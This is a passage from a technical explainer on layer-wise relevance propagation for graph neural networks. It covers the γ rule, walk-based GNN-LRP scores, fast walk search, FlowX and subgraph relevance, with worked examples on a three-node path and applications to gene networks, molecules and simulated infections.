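$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j \left(w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+\right)}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} \left(w_{j'k} + \gamma w_{j'k}^+\right)} R_k.$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the weights in the example become 2 and −0.9, which add up to 1.1.

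| Rule | Input with weight 1 | Input with weight −0.9 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | −9 | 1 |
| ε = 0.1 | 5 | −4.5 | 0.5 |
| γ = 1 | 1.82 | −0.82 | 1 |
| Positive weights only | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For a neuron with no bias and no negative inputs, the γ rule also limits cancellation. Let the positive contributions add up to $P$ and the negative ones to $-N$. An active neuron has $N < P$, so the new denominator, $(1+\gamma)P - N$, is greater than $\gamma P$. The positive scores therefore add up to less than $(1+\gamma)/\gamma$ times the neuron's relevance, or less than twice the relevance when $\gamma = 1$. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024) describes a generalised rule for inputs of either sign.

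The last row of the table is the limit for very large γ, where the rule becomes positive-only. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* points out that using this rule in every layer is equivalent to excitation backpropagation. On the three-node path, excitation backpropagation gives scores of 0.31, 0.38 and 0.31, which are the LRP scores divided by the output.

Smaller scores aren't necessarily more faithful. In the example, setting the input with the negative weight to 0 would raise the output from 1 to 10, so the basic rule's score of −9 describes that change exactly. The positive-only rule gives this input a score of 0. The argument for γ is that in deep networks the basic rule produces scores like the −9 all over the input, and most of them are noise. Samek and colleagues trace the noise to gradients, which fluctuate more erratically as layers are added.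 In a ReLU network the basic rule gives the same scores as Input×Gradient, so it has the same problem.

Schnake and colleagues tested LRP and Input×Gradient node scores by adding nodes to an empty graph, most relevant first, and averaging the network's output over the additions. On a synthetic task, LRP gave a GCN a higher average than Input×Gradient did (2.29 against 2.00). For another type of graph network, the average was 1.39 with LRP, −0.87 with Input×Gradient and 0.04 with a random order. But when they removed the least relevant nodes first, Input×Gradient disturbed the GCN's output less than LRP did (2.36 against 2.55). The advantage of the γ rule therefore depends on the network and the test.

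Users also have to choose γ. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) says the main drawback of the modified rules is that users must adjust or mix them for each dataset. Samek and colleagues suggest the positive-only rule as a default for new ReLU networks because it has no parameters to tune.

### Biases and irrelevant inputs

A bias takes part in a neuron's sum but belongs to no node. Bach and colleagues show that under the basic rule the inputs of neuron $k$ receive

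$$R_k\left(1 - \frac{b_k}{z_k}\right)$$

in total, and the bias absorbs the rest. Suppose two inputs contribute 2 and 1, the bias is −1 and the neuron's relevance equals its value of 2. The inputs then get 2 and 1, which is more than the neuron had, and the bias gets −1. Over many layers these differences add up, so the node scores can miss the output by a wide margin.

Leaving the bias out of the denominator restores conservation. The inputs then get 1.33 and 0.67, but these scores include the bias's share, which came from neither input. A perfect sum is therefore poor evidence that the individual scores are right.

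*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that some rules can assign relevance to an input that has no effect on the output. For example, suppose an input $x$ feeds two hidden neurons whose contributions cancel, so that the output is $x - x + y$. With $x = y = 1$, the positive-only rule assigns half of the output to $x$, although changing $x$ would not change the output. The basic rule assigns $x$ a total of 0.

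### Gene networks for individual breast cancer patients

Chereda and colleagues applied the positive-only rule to their model of breast cancer, in which all patients share one protein network. They combined ten public datasets of gene activity. Of the patients, 393 developed distant metastases within five years, and 576 had none during five to ten years of follow-up.

Their graph network is a more general version of the GCN. Each layer combines features from nodes up to several steps apart, using a polynomial of a matrix derived from the adjacency matrix. The network has two such layers with 32 filters each, maximum pooling, and two ordinary layers of 512 and 128 neurons before the output. In cross-validation it classified 76.1% of patients correctly, compared with 74.2% for a random forest, a standard method that did not use the protein network. With standard errors of 1.3 and 1.7 points,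 the difference is not convincing.

To apply LRP, they multiplied out each layer's polynomial into one large weight matrix, making it an ordinary layer. They also subtracted the lowest measured value from all the data, because the rule requires non-negative inputs. After retraining the model on 872 patients, they passed the relevance back from the predicted class for each of the other 97. Each patient's subnetwork consists of the 140 genes with the highest relevance, minus any without a neighbour in the selection, which leaves about 130. They chose 140 based on how many genes they could display legibly.

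One gene, EEF1A1, appeared in the subnetworks of all 97 patients. VIM, which has a role in the spread of tumours, appeared for 30 of the 39 patients with metastases and 46 of the 58 without, almost the same proportion. The presence of these genes alone therefore can't explain why patients got different labels. The scores and activity levels were more informative in four patients examined closely. VIM was highly active and among the most relevant genes in the two with metastases, but less relevant and unusually inactive in the two without. The oestrogen receptor gene ESR1 appeared in the subnetworks of both patients whose cancer subtype typically depends on that receptor. The subnetworks also contained known drug targets, such as ERBB2 and EGFR.

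Chereda and colleagues checked the method in several ways:

- They trained the same kind of network on handwritten digits, where it reached 99.0% accuracy, and compared the resulting maps by eye with LRP maps from an ordinary image network.
- They trained another on blood vessel cells with and without an inflammatory signal. The selected genes overlapped significantly, in five of eight test samples, with the group of genes that an earlier study had linked most strongly to the signal.
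- For the 79 test patients with correct predictions, they found that the subnetworks were rich in signalling pathways with known links to cancer.
- They tried SHAP, a method that estimates each input's average effect on the output, and got mostly isolated genes, whereas the LRP subnetworks were mostly connected.

All of these checks assess only plausibility. None altered the selected genes to see whether the prediction changed, and Chereda and colleagues acknowledge that experimental validation is missing. Connectedness is also weak evidence, because the rule passes relevance back along the edges and will tend to favour neighbouring genes whatever the biology. Chereda and colleagues also report that shuffling the proteins' positions in the network left the accuracy unchanged. They suspect the filters reach far enough to pick up the patterns anyway, since any two proteins are less than six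 steps apart. If so, the model could predict metastasis about as well with the wrong edges.

The choice of rule affects which genes can appear in the explanation. Relevance is proportional to the input, so a gene at the lowest measured level gets none, even if that low level indicates metastasis. The positive-only rule also leaves out genes that counted against the prediction, which a doctor might want to see.

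### What a node score leaves out

Even a well-chosen rule gives each node only one number. Schnake and colleagues object that this number can't show whether a node matters by itself or through its connections to other nodes. Suppose $x$ is 1 if an atom is nitrogen, $y$ is 1 if its neighbour is oxygen, and both are 1. One network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$, which is positive only when both atoms are present. Another computes $0.5x + 0.5y$, where each atom counts separately. Both output 1, and with the bias left out of the denominator, LRP gives each atom 0.5 in both networks. But setting $x$ to 0 lowers the output to 0 in the first network and only to 0.5 in the second.

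On the three-node path, node 1's score of 0.92 also combines contributions from different walks. Only 0.25 of it stays at node 1 through both layers, and the other 0.67 travels along walks that include node 2.

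## Scoring walks through the layers

A node's score is the sum of the scores of all walks that start at that node. GNN-LRP, Schnake and colleagues' extension of LRP to graphs, scores each walk separately. For the three-node path, this gives 17 scores instead of 3.

Scoring edges would also give more detail than scoring nodes, but it wouldn't show how the edges combine. *FlowX* (Gui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a traffic jam at a junction with two roads in and two roads out. An explanation may correctly mark all four roads without showing which exit the cars from a given entry road take, which a planner needs to know before building an overpass. Walks that enter by the same road but leave by different ones get separate scores.

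### The output as a polynomial in the edge weights

LRP and the gradient methods for nodes treat the node features as the network's input, whereas Schnake and colleagues treat the graph itself, the matrix $\Lambda$, as the input. Because $\Lambda$ enters at every layer, the output contains products of its entries.

The running example shows this directly. Let $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ be the weights of the three self-loops, $p$ the weight of the edge between nodes 1 and 2, and $q$ the weight of the edge between nodes 2 and 3. All features and trained weights are 1, so the output is

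$$f = u_1^2 + u_2^2 + u_3^2 + 2u_1p + 2u_2p + 2u_2q + 2u_3q + 2p^2 + 2q^2 + 2pq.$$

Every term multiplies two edge weights because the network has two layers. The coefficients add up to 17, the number of walks. For instance, $2u_1p$ stands for the walks (1, 1, 2) and (2, 1, 1), which use the same self-loop and the same edge in opposite orders.

As long as the same neurons stay active, each ReLU in a trained network either passes a value on unchanged or blocks it, so the output is a polynomial in the edge weights. Changing $\Lambda$ can switch neurons on or off, so the same polynomial does not hold for every $\Lambda$.

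Schnake and colleagues prove that the output then divides exactly into contributions from groups of edges. They assume that every layer and the readout are piecewise linear, and that doubling the input of any of them doubles its output, which rules out biases. For a network with $L$ layers,

$$f(\Lambda) = \sum_{B} R_B, \qquad R_B = \frac{1}{\alpha_B!}\,\frac{\partial^L f}{\partial\lambda_1 \cdots \partial\lambda_L}\,\lambda_1 \cdots \lambda_L.$$

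Each group $B$ contains $L$ edges with weights $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_L$, and the same edge may occur more than once. To correct for repeats, the derivative is divided by $\alpha_B!$, the product of the factorials of how often each edge occurs. For the group that uses edge $p$ twice, the second derivative is 4 and $\alpha_B!$ is 2, so the contribution is $2p^2 = 0.33$.

The proof expands $f$ as a Taylor series around $s\Lambda$, the same graph with all its weights multiplied by a small positive number $s$. Without biases, this scaling multiplies every neuron's input by a positive number, so no neuron switches on or off and $f$ remains the same polynomial in the edge weights, with every term of degree $L$. The series has no terms above order $L$, since differentiating this polynomial more than $L$ times gives zero. Derivatives of order below $L$ still contain at least one edge weight in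 every term, so they vanish as $s$ approaches zero, leaving only the terms of order $L$.

These contributions differ from the effect of deleting an edge. Setting $p$ to zero in the formula lowers the output by 1.35, to 1.62. Deleting the edge from the graph gives 3, because the degrees change too. The formula treats the entries of $\Lambda$ as independent, but they depend on each other when the network normalises by degree.

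### From groups of edges to walks

Derivatives of order $L$ are difficult to compute for a large network. Schnake and colleagues avoid them by treating the copy of $\Lambda$ in each layer as a separate input. A group of edges then splits into walks, and a chain of ordinary first derivatives gives the score of each walk. They call this version GNN-GI, for "gradient × input". With $\lambda^{(l)}_{ab}$ as the weight from node $a$ to node $b$ in layer $l$, the two steps for a two-layer network are

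$$R_{(m_1,m_2)} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial \lambda^{(2)}_{m_1m_2}}\,\lambda^{(2)}_{m_1m_2}, \qquad R_{(m_0,m_1,m_2)} = \frac{\partial R_{(m_1,m_2)}}{\partial \lambda^{(1)}_{m_0m_1}}\,\lambda^{(1)}_{m_0m_1}.$$

For the walk (1, 2, 3), the derivative of the output with respect to the second-layer weight from node 2 to node 3 is node 2's first-layer value, 1.15. Multiplying this by the weight, 0.41, gives 0.47, the total that passes from node 2 to node 3 in the second layer. Of this total, $0.41 \times 0.41 = 0.17$ came from node 1.

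In this simple network, every walk's score is the product of the two weights along it.

| Walks | Score of each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1), (3, 3, 3) | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| (1, 1, 2), (2, 1, 1), (3, 3, 2), (2, 3, 3) | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| (1, 2, 3), (3, 2, 1), (1, 2, 1), (3, 2, 3), (2, 1, 2), (2, 3, 2) | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| (1, 2, 2), (2, 2, 1), (3, 2, 2), (2, 2, 3) | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| (2, 2, 2) | 0.11 | 0.11 |
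| All 17 walks | | 2.97 |

Adding up the walk scores by first node gives back the LRP node scores of 0.92, 1.12 and 0.92. Grouping the walks by how many different nodes they visit gives totals of 0.61 for walks that stay at one node, 2.03 for walks that visit exactly two, and 0.33 for the two walks that visit all three.

### The propagation rule

GNN-GI shares the problems of other gradient methods with noise and biases. GNN-LRP therefore replaces each gradient step with an LRP step, usually with the γ rule. When a walk goes from node $j$ to node $i$ in a GCN layer, feature $a$ of node $j$ receives

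$$R_a^{(j,i,\dots)} = \sum_b \frac{\Lambda_{ij} H_{ja} W^{\gamma}_{ab}}{\sum_{j',a'} \Lambda_{ij'} H_{j'a'} W^{\gamma}_{a'b}}\, R_b^{(i,\dots)}, \qquad W^{\gamma} = W + \gamma W^+.$$

Here $R_b^{(i,\dots)}$ is the relevance that has reached feature $b$ of node $i$ along the later part of the walk. Ordinary LRP uses the same fraction but also sums the relevance from every node $i$ that $j$ feeds into, which merges the walks. GNN-LRP sums the relevance only over the features of the one node $i$ on the walk. The walk's score is the sum of the relevance over the first node's features at the input layer.

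With $\gamma = 0$ the rule reduces to GNN-GI. In the running example, γ makes no difference because no weights are negative and the extra factor cancels. In general, GNN-LRP with a positive γ has no closed formula like the one for $R_B$. Schnake and colleagues instead justify it layer by layer, treating each neuron's step as a separate small Taylor expansion. This requires each neuron's relevance to be roughly its activation times a constant. They show that the GCN rule preserves this form from one layer to the next, but a similar rule that first merges all of a node's features does not. GNN-LRP is therefore supported by an approximation and by tests, not by the exact theorem that supports GNN-GI.

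Walk scores also don't fully solve the problem of the nitrogen and oxygen atoms. If a single layer combines the two at the nitrogen atom, two one-step walks lead there, one from each atom. Each walk gets a score of 0.5 whether the layer needs both atoms or counts them separately, just as each node did. Walk scores show how information combines over successive layers, but not whether a single neuron needed both of its inputs.

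### Computing a score with automatic differentiation

Deep learning software can compute gradients automatically, and Schnake and colleagues use this to avoid programming the rule by hand. They rewrite each layer so that its output stays the same but its gradient follows the γ rule. With $Z = \Lambda H$, the new layer is

$$P = Z W^{\gamma}, \qquad Q = P \odot \left[\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(ZW)}{P}\right]_{\text{const}}, \qquad H' = Q \odot M_i + [Q]_{\text{const}} \odot (1 - M_i).$$

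The multiplication $\odot$ and the division both work entry by entry. The software treats anything in square brackets as a constant when it differentiates. $Q$ equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(ZW)$, as in the original layer, but its gradient now passes through $P$. The mask $M_i$ is 1 for the features of node $i$ and 0 for all others, so the gradient passes only through node $i$.

To score a walk, the user sets one mask per layer, each for the node the walk visits in that layer. The software then computes the gradient of the output with respect to the first node's input features. The score is the sum of each feature times its gradient. For the walk (1, 2, 3), the gradient is 0.17 and the feature is 1, so the score is 0.17.

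Removing the mask at one layer gives the total for all walks that differ only at that layer. But a complete explanation needs a separate forward and backward pass for every walk. Schnake and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce this computation. A user can score walks between groups of nodes first and expand only the best ones, or abandon a walk once little relevance is left on it. On a regular grid, one pass can handle many walks if they are far enough apart. This let them cover a whole block of an image classifier with 49 passes.

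### Adding and pruning nodes

To compare GNN-LRP with other methods, Schnake and colleagues use each explanation to estimate how much any subgraph contributes to the output. For methods that score individual nodes or edges, the estimate is the sum of those scores within the subgraph. For GNN-LRP and GNN-GI, which score groups of edges, it is the sum of the scores of all groups that lie entirely inside the subgraph.

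The tests are the same two that compared LRP with Input×Gradient node scores. The first starts with an empty graph and repeatedly adds the node that gives the highest estimate, and a higher average output is better. The second starts with the full graph and repeatedly removes the node whose removal changes the estimate least, and a smaller average change in the output is better.

The table shows results for two GCNs. One classifies synthetic 20-node graphs by whether they have a few well-connected hubs or more evenly spread edges. The other classifies the sentiment of sentences from their grammatical structure, with an accuracy of about 77%.

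| Method | Adding, synthetic | Adding, sentiment | Pruning, synthetic | Pruning, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNN-LRP | 2.72 | 20.05 | 1.93 | 20.12 |
| GNNExplainer | 2.65 | 20.23 | 2.10 | 20.37 |
| GNN-GI | 1.86 | 19.95 | 2.20 | 20.72 |
| LRP node scores | 2.29 | 19.58 | 2.55 | 21.16 |
| Input×Gradient node scores | 2.00 | 19.34 | 2.36 | 21.43 |
| Random order | 0.75 | 15.27 | 3.39 | 22.89 |

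GNN-LRP did best in both pruning tests. In the adding tests, it narrowly beat GNNExplainer on the synthetic graphs (2.72 against 2.65) and narrowly lost to it on sentiment (20.05 against 20.23). Schnake and colleagues' conclusion that GNN-LRP is systematically the best method in their benchmark is therefore too strong for GCNs, although the method did lead on their other types of network, sometimes by a wide margin. The paper gives no error margins, so it's unclear whether the small differences are meaningful.

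When nodes were added to synthetic graphs, GNN-GI did worse than Input×Gradient node scores, even though both rely on the same gradients. This suggests that scoring walks is not enough by itself to outperform scoring nodes. The γ rule seems to account for much of GNN-LRP's advantage in this test.

Schnake and colleagues point out that adding nodes one at a time may underestimate walk-based methods. If two nodes matter only together, neither looks useful by itself, so the procedure may add both too late.

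### What walks have revealed about trained models

On the synthetic graphs, a walk-based explanation attributes the "hub" label mostly to walks that pass through or stay at the best-connected node. Low-degree nodes get scores near zero or slightly negative. These scores fit how Schnake and colleagues built the classes.

The sentiment model gave more surprising results. In one sentence, walks connected to "Hugh Grant" counted as positive and walks connected to "Sandra Bullock" as negative. Averaging the scores over the whole dataset also put "lewis" among the most positive single words. The averages are useful because they reveal such a bias without anyone reading through individual explanations. Replacing the names and rerunning the model would be an easy way to confirm the bias, but Schnake and colleagues don't report doing so.

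They also explained SchNet, a graph network that predicts the energy of a molecule from its atoms and the distances between them. Across 1,000 molecules, double and triple bonds contributed more to the predicted stability than single bonds. SchNet receives no information about bond types, so it must have learned something equivalent from the distances.

Walk scores measure interactions between atoms without changing the input. Chemists could also move one atom and observe how another atom's share of the energy changes, but *Analyzing Atomic Interactions in Molecules as Learned by Neural Networks* (2025) explains why this is unreliable. Moving an atom changes its distance to all the others, so the cause of the energy change remains unclear, and the new arrangement may be unlike anything in the training data.

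*Peering inside the black box by learning the relevance of many-body functions* (Bonneau, Lederer and colleagues, 2025) applies GNN-LRP to networks that predict the energy of liquid water and liquid methane, with each molecule as one node. It groups the walks by the set of nodes they visit, which separates two-molecule interactions from three-molecule ones. The three-molecule contributions were close to zero in methane but substantial in water, where a chemist would expect them because of hydrogen bonding. Two different network designs gave similar results.

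Bonneau and colleagues also built a model of methane with only pair interactions, and it correctly reproduced the liquid's structure. This check doesn't depend on relevance scores. It shows that methane can be described without three-molecule interactions, though a network could in principle still have used them.

### Scoring the same walks by removal

Gui and colleagues' method, FlowX, scores the same walks, which they call message flows, by removing parts of the network. It starts from the Shapley value in game theory, which credits each member of a team with the change in the result when that member joins, averaged over possible teams. A walk can't be removed alone because it shares all its connections with other walks. FlowX therefore removes one connection in one layer at a time, in random order, and divides the change in output equally among the walks broken by the removal. It averages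 the results over about 50 random orders.

In the running example, suppose the first connection removed is the one from node 1 to node 2 in the first layer. This breaks the walks (1, 2, 1), (1, 2, 2) and (1, 2, 3) and lowers the output by 0.47. Dividing that drop equally gives each walk about 0.16, while their GNN-LRP scores are 0.17, 0.14 and 0.17. Removing connections in other orders breaks the walks in different combinations, which can reveal some of the differences that equal division hides.

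Gui and colleagues object that GNN-LRP follows the Gradient × Input scheme and may therefore be insensitive to the model's trained parameters. They base this on earlier work on saliency maps, in which some explanations hardly changed when researchers randomised the parameters. The objection applies most directly to GNN-GI. A test on graph networks is needed to show whether it also holds for GNN-LRP with a positive γ.

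Gui and colleagues tested FlowX on nine datasets, eight of them for graph labels, and it did better than most other methods, including GNN-LRP and GNN-GI. Versions with an additional training step did better still. But that step rewards explanations for changing the prediction when removed, or for preserving it when kept, which is almost the same thing the experiments measure. GNN-LRP has no such training. Gui and colleagues also converted all explanations to edge scores before comparing them, so the results provide little evidence about whether the individual walk scores are right.

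They tested walks more directly on synthetic traffic maps with 20 junctions, where the label depends on whether more car flows or bicycle flows cross the busiest junction. Methods that score walks had to select a smaller fraction of their candidates than other methods to recover all the true flows. This comparison favours walks, because a graph has many more walks than edges, so the same number of selected items is a smaller fraction.

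### Finding the best walks without listing them all

Most users need only the most relevant walks. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) presents two algorithms that find these without scoring every walk. Both use the fact that a walk's relevance is a product with one factor per layer. Xiong and colleagues also used this fact in 2022 to add up the relevance of all the walks inside a subgraph.

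EMP-neu (exact max-product search for neuron-level walks) starts at the last layer and works back to the input layer to find the best walks. For every neuron, it stores the best next step towards the output and the product of the factors from there on. This is enough because the best way to continue from a neuron doesn't depend on how a walk arrived there. At the input layer, the algorithm picks the neuron with the largest product and follows the stored steps.

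The running example has one neuron per node, so the search is easy to follow:

1. From node 1 in the first layer, the best step to the last layer is the self-loop, with weight 0.5. From node 2, the best step is either edge, with weight 0.41.
2. From node 1 at the input, staying put gives $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, while moving to node 2 gives $0.41 \times 0.41 = 0.17$. The stored step is therefore the self-loop.
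3. The largest product at the input is 0.25, which belongs to (1, 1, 1) and, by symmetry, to (3, 3, 3).

Suppose the algorithm picks (1, 1, 1). To find the next-best walk, it groups the remaining walks by where they first differ from (1, 1, 1). The best walk that starts at another node is (3, 3, 3), which scores 0.25. The best walks that start at node 1 and then move to another node are (1, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 3), which tie at 0.17. The best walk that begins (1, 1) and ends at another node is (1, 1, 2), which scores 0.20. The next-best walk is therefore (3, 3, 3). The algorithm can repeat this division to find as many walks as the user wants, reusing most of the stored results.

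Negative factors complicate the search, because two of them multiply to a positive number. EMP-neu therefore ranks walks by absolute relevance and drops the negative ones afterwards. In molecules from MUTAG, more than half of the top walks were positive when γ was at least 0.2, so finding and dropping the negative ones wastes little time. EMP-neu took 3.4 seconds to find the top 100 walks in one BA-2motif graph, and its ranking agreed with the one from scoring every walk, which took over three hours.

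However, long lists of neuron-level routes can be repetitive. In that graph, the top 54 routes all stayed within the same five nodes, went through the same neurons and had nearly identical scores. The most relevant walk between nodes may also be missing from the top of the list, because its relevance can be spread across many weak routes.

### Approximate search over nodes

AMP-ave (approximate max-product search by averaging) searches directly for walks between nodes. The shortcut of EMP-neu fails here because a node-level score is a sum over many neurons, and the best choice of node depends on which of those neurons matter further down. Suppose a walk can reach a node from either of two nodes above it, A or B. A passes a relevance of 3 to the node's first neuron, and B passes 2 to its second neuron. If only the second neuron passes relevance on to the next node of the walk, B is the better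 choice.

AMP-ave would choose A, because it compares only the totals. This is correct if all the neurons of a node pass on their relevance in the same way, as the method assumes. After each choice, the algorithm carries forward the full relevance of every neuron, so the score of any walk it returns is exact, and its only possible error is missing a better walk.

Xiong and colleagues measured how similarly the neurons behave in networks trained on BA-2motif, MUTAG, Mutagenicity and Graph-SST2. The average cosine similarity between a neuron's pattern of shares and the mean pattern was above 0.8 on all four datasets. But cosine similarity compares only proportions, and the assumption also requires the amounts to be similar. A comparison of AMP-ave with an exhaustive search on ten graphs per dataset provides better evidence. AMP-ave found most of the true top walks when γ was at least 0.2 but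 did poorly when γ was 0. It has no theoretical guarantee of accuracy.

The speedup is very large. The table gives times in seconds on a laptop processor for BA-2motif and for a dataset of simulated infections with 1,000 nodes per graph.

| Method | BA-2motif | Infections |
|---|---|---|
| AMP-ave, best walk | 0.003 | 0.137 |
| AMP-ave, top 25 | 0.123 | 1.217 |
| AMP-ave, top 1,000 | 2.574 | 86.006 |
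| GNNExplainer | 0.371 | 60.621 |
| All walks | 15.879 | more than $10^{11}$ |

Scoring every walk in an infection graph would take over 3,000 years. On BA-2motif it takes 15.9 seconds, which is slow but feasible. An exhaustive search also finds walks that count against the prediction, whereas AMP-ave returns only walks that support it. For the mutagenic molecule 1,4-naphthalenediamine, AMP-ave's top ten walks covered an NH₂ group and the adjacent carbon ring. The full set of walks also marked carbon atoms elsewhere in the molecule as evidence against mutagenicity.

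### Tracing infections

The infection dataset tests whether the top walks match a known sequence of events. Xiong and colleagues simulated an epidemic among 1,000 people, starting with 2% of them infected. In each of four time steps, every infected person infected each contact with a probability of 0.6, and nobody recovered. A four-layer GCN then learned to predict who would be infected at the end, which is a node-level task because each person gets a label. The network was right 82.5% of the time, close to the 83.1% achievable with full knowledge of the simulation's rules.

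For each infected person, the simulation recorded the chain of infections that led to them. Since the network has one layer per time step, each chain corresponds to a walk. The top five walks from AMP-ave included the true chain in 94.22% of cases. Two simpler methods, which built chains from high-scoring edges, did clearly worse.

The result is good evidence that walk scores can recover a process that runs along walks. A graph's label is harder to explain because it has no target node where every relevant walk must end. The infection task may also offer few chains to choose from. In the example Xiong and colleagues illustrate, only three chains could have infected the person, and these were the top three walks. For a molecule, chemists usually want to know which group of atoms produced the label, so the explanation has to combine the relevance of many walks into a score for a subgraph.

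## Scoring a subgraph from the walks inside it

To say how much a nitro group contributed to the label "mutagenic", a chemist needs one score for all three of its atoms. Schnake and colleagues define the relevance of a subgraph $S$ as the total relevance of the walks that never leave it:

$$R_S = \sum_{m_0 \in S}\,\sum_{m_1 \in S} \cdots \sum_{m_L \in S} R_{(m_0, m_1, \dots, m_L)}.$$

On the three-node path, eight of the 17 walks stay within nodes 1 and 2. One scores 0.25, two score 0.20 each, two 0.17 each, two 0.14 each and one 0.11. Their unrounded scores add up to 1.37. The LRP scores of the two nodes add up to 2.05, because they also include walks that start at one of these nodes and then visit node 3.

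### Why adding up the walks is slow

Nodes 1 and 2 are neighbours and both have self-loops, so each extra layer doubles the number of walks within the pair. There are 8 walks with two layers, 16 with three and 256 with seven. In general, a subgraph of $|S|$ nodes has up to $|S|^{L+1}$ walks with $L$ layers, or up to 390,625 for five nodes and seven layers.

Xiong and colleagues timed the direct summation for five-node subgraphs of BA-2motif graphs. It took 0.22 seconds in a network with three layers, 6.1 seconds with five and 142 seconds with seven. Each addition of two layers multiplied the time by roughly 25, as expected if each layer multiplies the number of node sequences by five.

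### Moving the sums inside the product

At the machine learning conference ICML in 2022, Xiong and colleagues presented a way to get the same total without going through the walks. Let the matrix $T^{(l)}_{ji}$ contain the fractions from the GNN-LRP rule, which determine how much relevance node $i$ in layer $l+1$ passes back to node $j$ in layer $l$. Let $r_i$ hold the relevance of node $i$'s final features. In a two-layer network, a walk's relevance is then the product

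$$R_{(m_0,m_1,m_2)} = \mathbf{1}^{\top}\, T^{(0)}_{m_0m_1}\, T^{(1)}_{m_1m_2}\, r_{m_2},$$

where $\mathbf{1}^{\top}$ adds up the input features of the first node. The subgraph's relevance is the sum of this product over all three positions, and each sum can move to the right until it reaches the first factor that depends on it:

$$R_S = \sum_{m_0\in S} \mathbf{1}^{\top} \sum_{m_1\in S} T^{(0)}_{m_0m_1} \Big( \sum_{m_2\in S} T^{(1)}_{m_1m_2}\, r_{m_2} \Big).$$

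This is the same step as rewriting $ab + ac$ as $a(b + c)$. The expression in brackets depends on $m_1$ but not on $m_0$, so the computer can work it out once for each $m_1$ and reuse it for every starting node. With more layers, the same step applies at each of them and gives a rule for passing relevance back:

$$v_j^{(l)} = \sum_{i\in S} T^{(l)}_{ji}\, v_i^{(l+1)}, \qquad v_i^{(L)} = r_i.$$

$R_S$ is the sum of $v_j^{(0)}$ over the features of all nodes $j$ in $S$. Xiong and colleagues call the method sGNN-LRP, for "subgraph GNN-LRP". If $S$ is the whole graph, the rule is ordinary LRP and $R_S$ equals the output.

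The table follows the rule for nodes 1 and 2 of the path.

| Relevance kept at | Node 1 | Node 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final features | 0.92 | 1.12 | 2.05 |
| First-layer features | 0.82 | 0.85 | 1.68 |
| Input features | 0.76 | 0.62 | 1.37 |

The total falls by 0.37 in the first backward step and by 0.30 in the second because the rule drops the amounts that would have gone to node 3. No step requires listing the eight walks.

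Each layer needs at most $|S|^2$ transfers between nodes, so $L$ layers need at most $L|S|^2$, or 175 for five nodes and seven layers. The masks that Schnake and colleagues used to score single walks by automatic differentiation also work here. The mask is set to 1 for every node in $S$ in every layer, and one forward and one backward pass give the score.

Xiong and colleagues found the rule through an analogy with a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the current position. In the analogy, a particle starts at the last layer and moves back one layer at a time, and the probability that it moves to a given neuron equals that neuron's share of the relevance. The relevance of $S$ then corresponds to the probability that the particle never leaves $S$. On the path all shares are positive, so this is a real probability, equal to 1.37 divided by 2.97, or 46%. A trained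 network usually has some negative shares, which can't be probabilities, but the algebra works for them too. The exact search for the best walks, which Xiong and colleagues published a year later, has the same structure with a maximum in place of each sum.

### How much time this saves

Xiong and colleagues averaged the times over 50 random graphs per dataset, again with five-node subgraphs. Most of the networks were Xu and colleagues' graph isomorphism networks (GINs), which sum over neighbours.

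| Dataset | Network | Summing walks (ms) | sGNN-LRP (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2motif | GIN, 3 layers | 224 | 4.2 |
| BA-2motif | GIN, 5 layers | 6,070 | 6.4 |
| BA-2motif | GIN, 7 layers | 142,000 | 9.8 |
| MUTAG | GIN, 3 layers | 4,230 | 28.9 |
| Mutagenicity | GIN, 3 layers | 4,280 | 26.7 |
| Reddit | GIN, 5 layers | failed | 195 |
| Graph-SST2 | GCN, 3 layers | 316,000 | 29.9 |

"Failed" means the computation ran out of memory or took longer than six minutes. The Reddit graphs have about 430 nodes on average. On BA-2motif, sGNN-LRP was also clearly faster than GNNExplainer and about as fast as Grad-CAM.

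Some of the speedup on Graph-SST2 comes from a more efficient implementation rather than from the algebra. Five nodes and three layers allow at most 625 walks, yet sGNN-LRP was more than 10,000 times faster than direct summation. The summation must have taken about half a second per walk, many times longer than sGNN-LRP needed for the whole subgraph. The BA-2motif times are better evidence of the algebra's benefit, because the summation time grows exponentially with depth while sGNN-LRP takes only slightly longer.

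One pass scores one subgraph. Choosing among thousands of candidates still takes thousands of passes.

### Separating a subgraph's interactions

A subgraph's relevance is usually different from the sum of the relevances of its parts. On the path, node 1 alone has a relevance of 0.25 and node 2 alone has 0.11, each from the one walk that stays on that node. Together they have a relevance of 1.37, of which 1.01 comes from walks that visit both nodes.

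Xiong and colleagues use the same subtraction to measure how kinds of atoms interact in a mutagenic molecule. For carbon, nitrogen and oxygen, they compute

$$R^{\text{int}}_{CNO} = R_{CNO} - R_{CN} - R_{CO} - R_{NO} + R_C + R_N + R_O,$$

where $R_{CN}$, for example, is the relevance of the subgraph that contains all the carbon and nitrogen atoms. Subtracting the three pairs removes every single-element walk twice, so the last three terms add these walks back once. In their example, carbon with nitrogen and nitrogen with oxygen both had strong joint contributions. This fits their finding about the nitro group and the neighbouring carbon ring.

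Schnake, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Symbolic XAI*, generalise this into a full decomposition of the output. They group the walks by the exact set of nodes visited:

| Nodes visited | Total relevance |
|---|---|
| Only 1 | 0.25 |
| Only 2 | 0.11 |
| Only 3 | 0.25 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.01 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.01 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.33 |

The group totals add up to 2.97. Each total provably equals the Harsanyi dividend of the subgraph relevances, a quantity from game theory that measures what a team achieves beyond the contributions of all its smaller teams. The formula above is the Harsanyi dividend for a team of three.

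### Discounting walks that step outside

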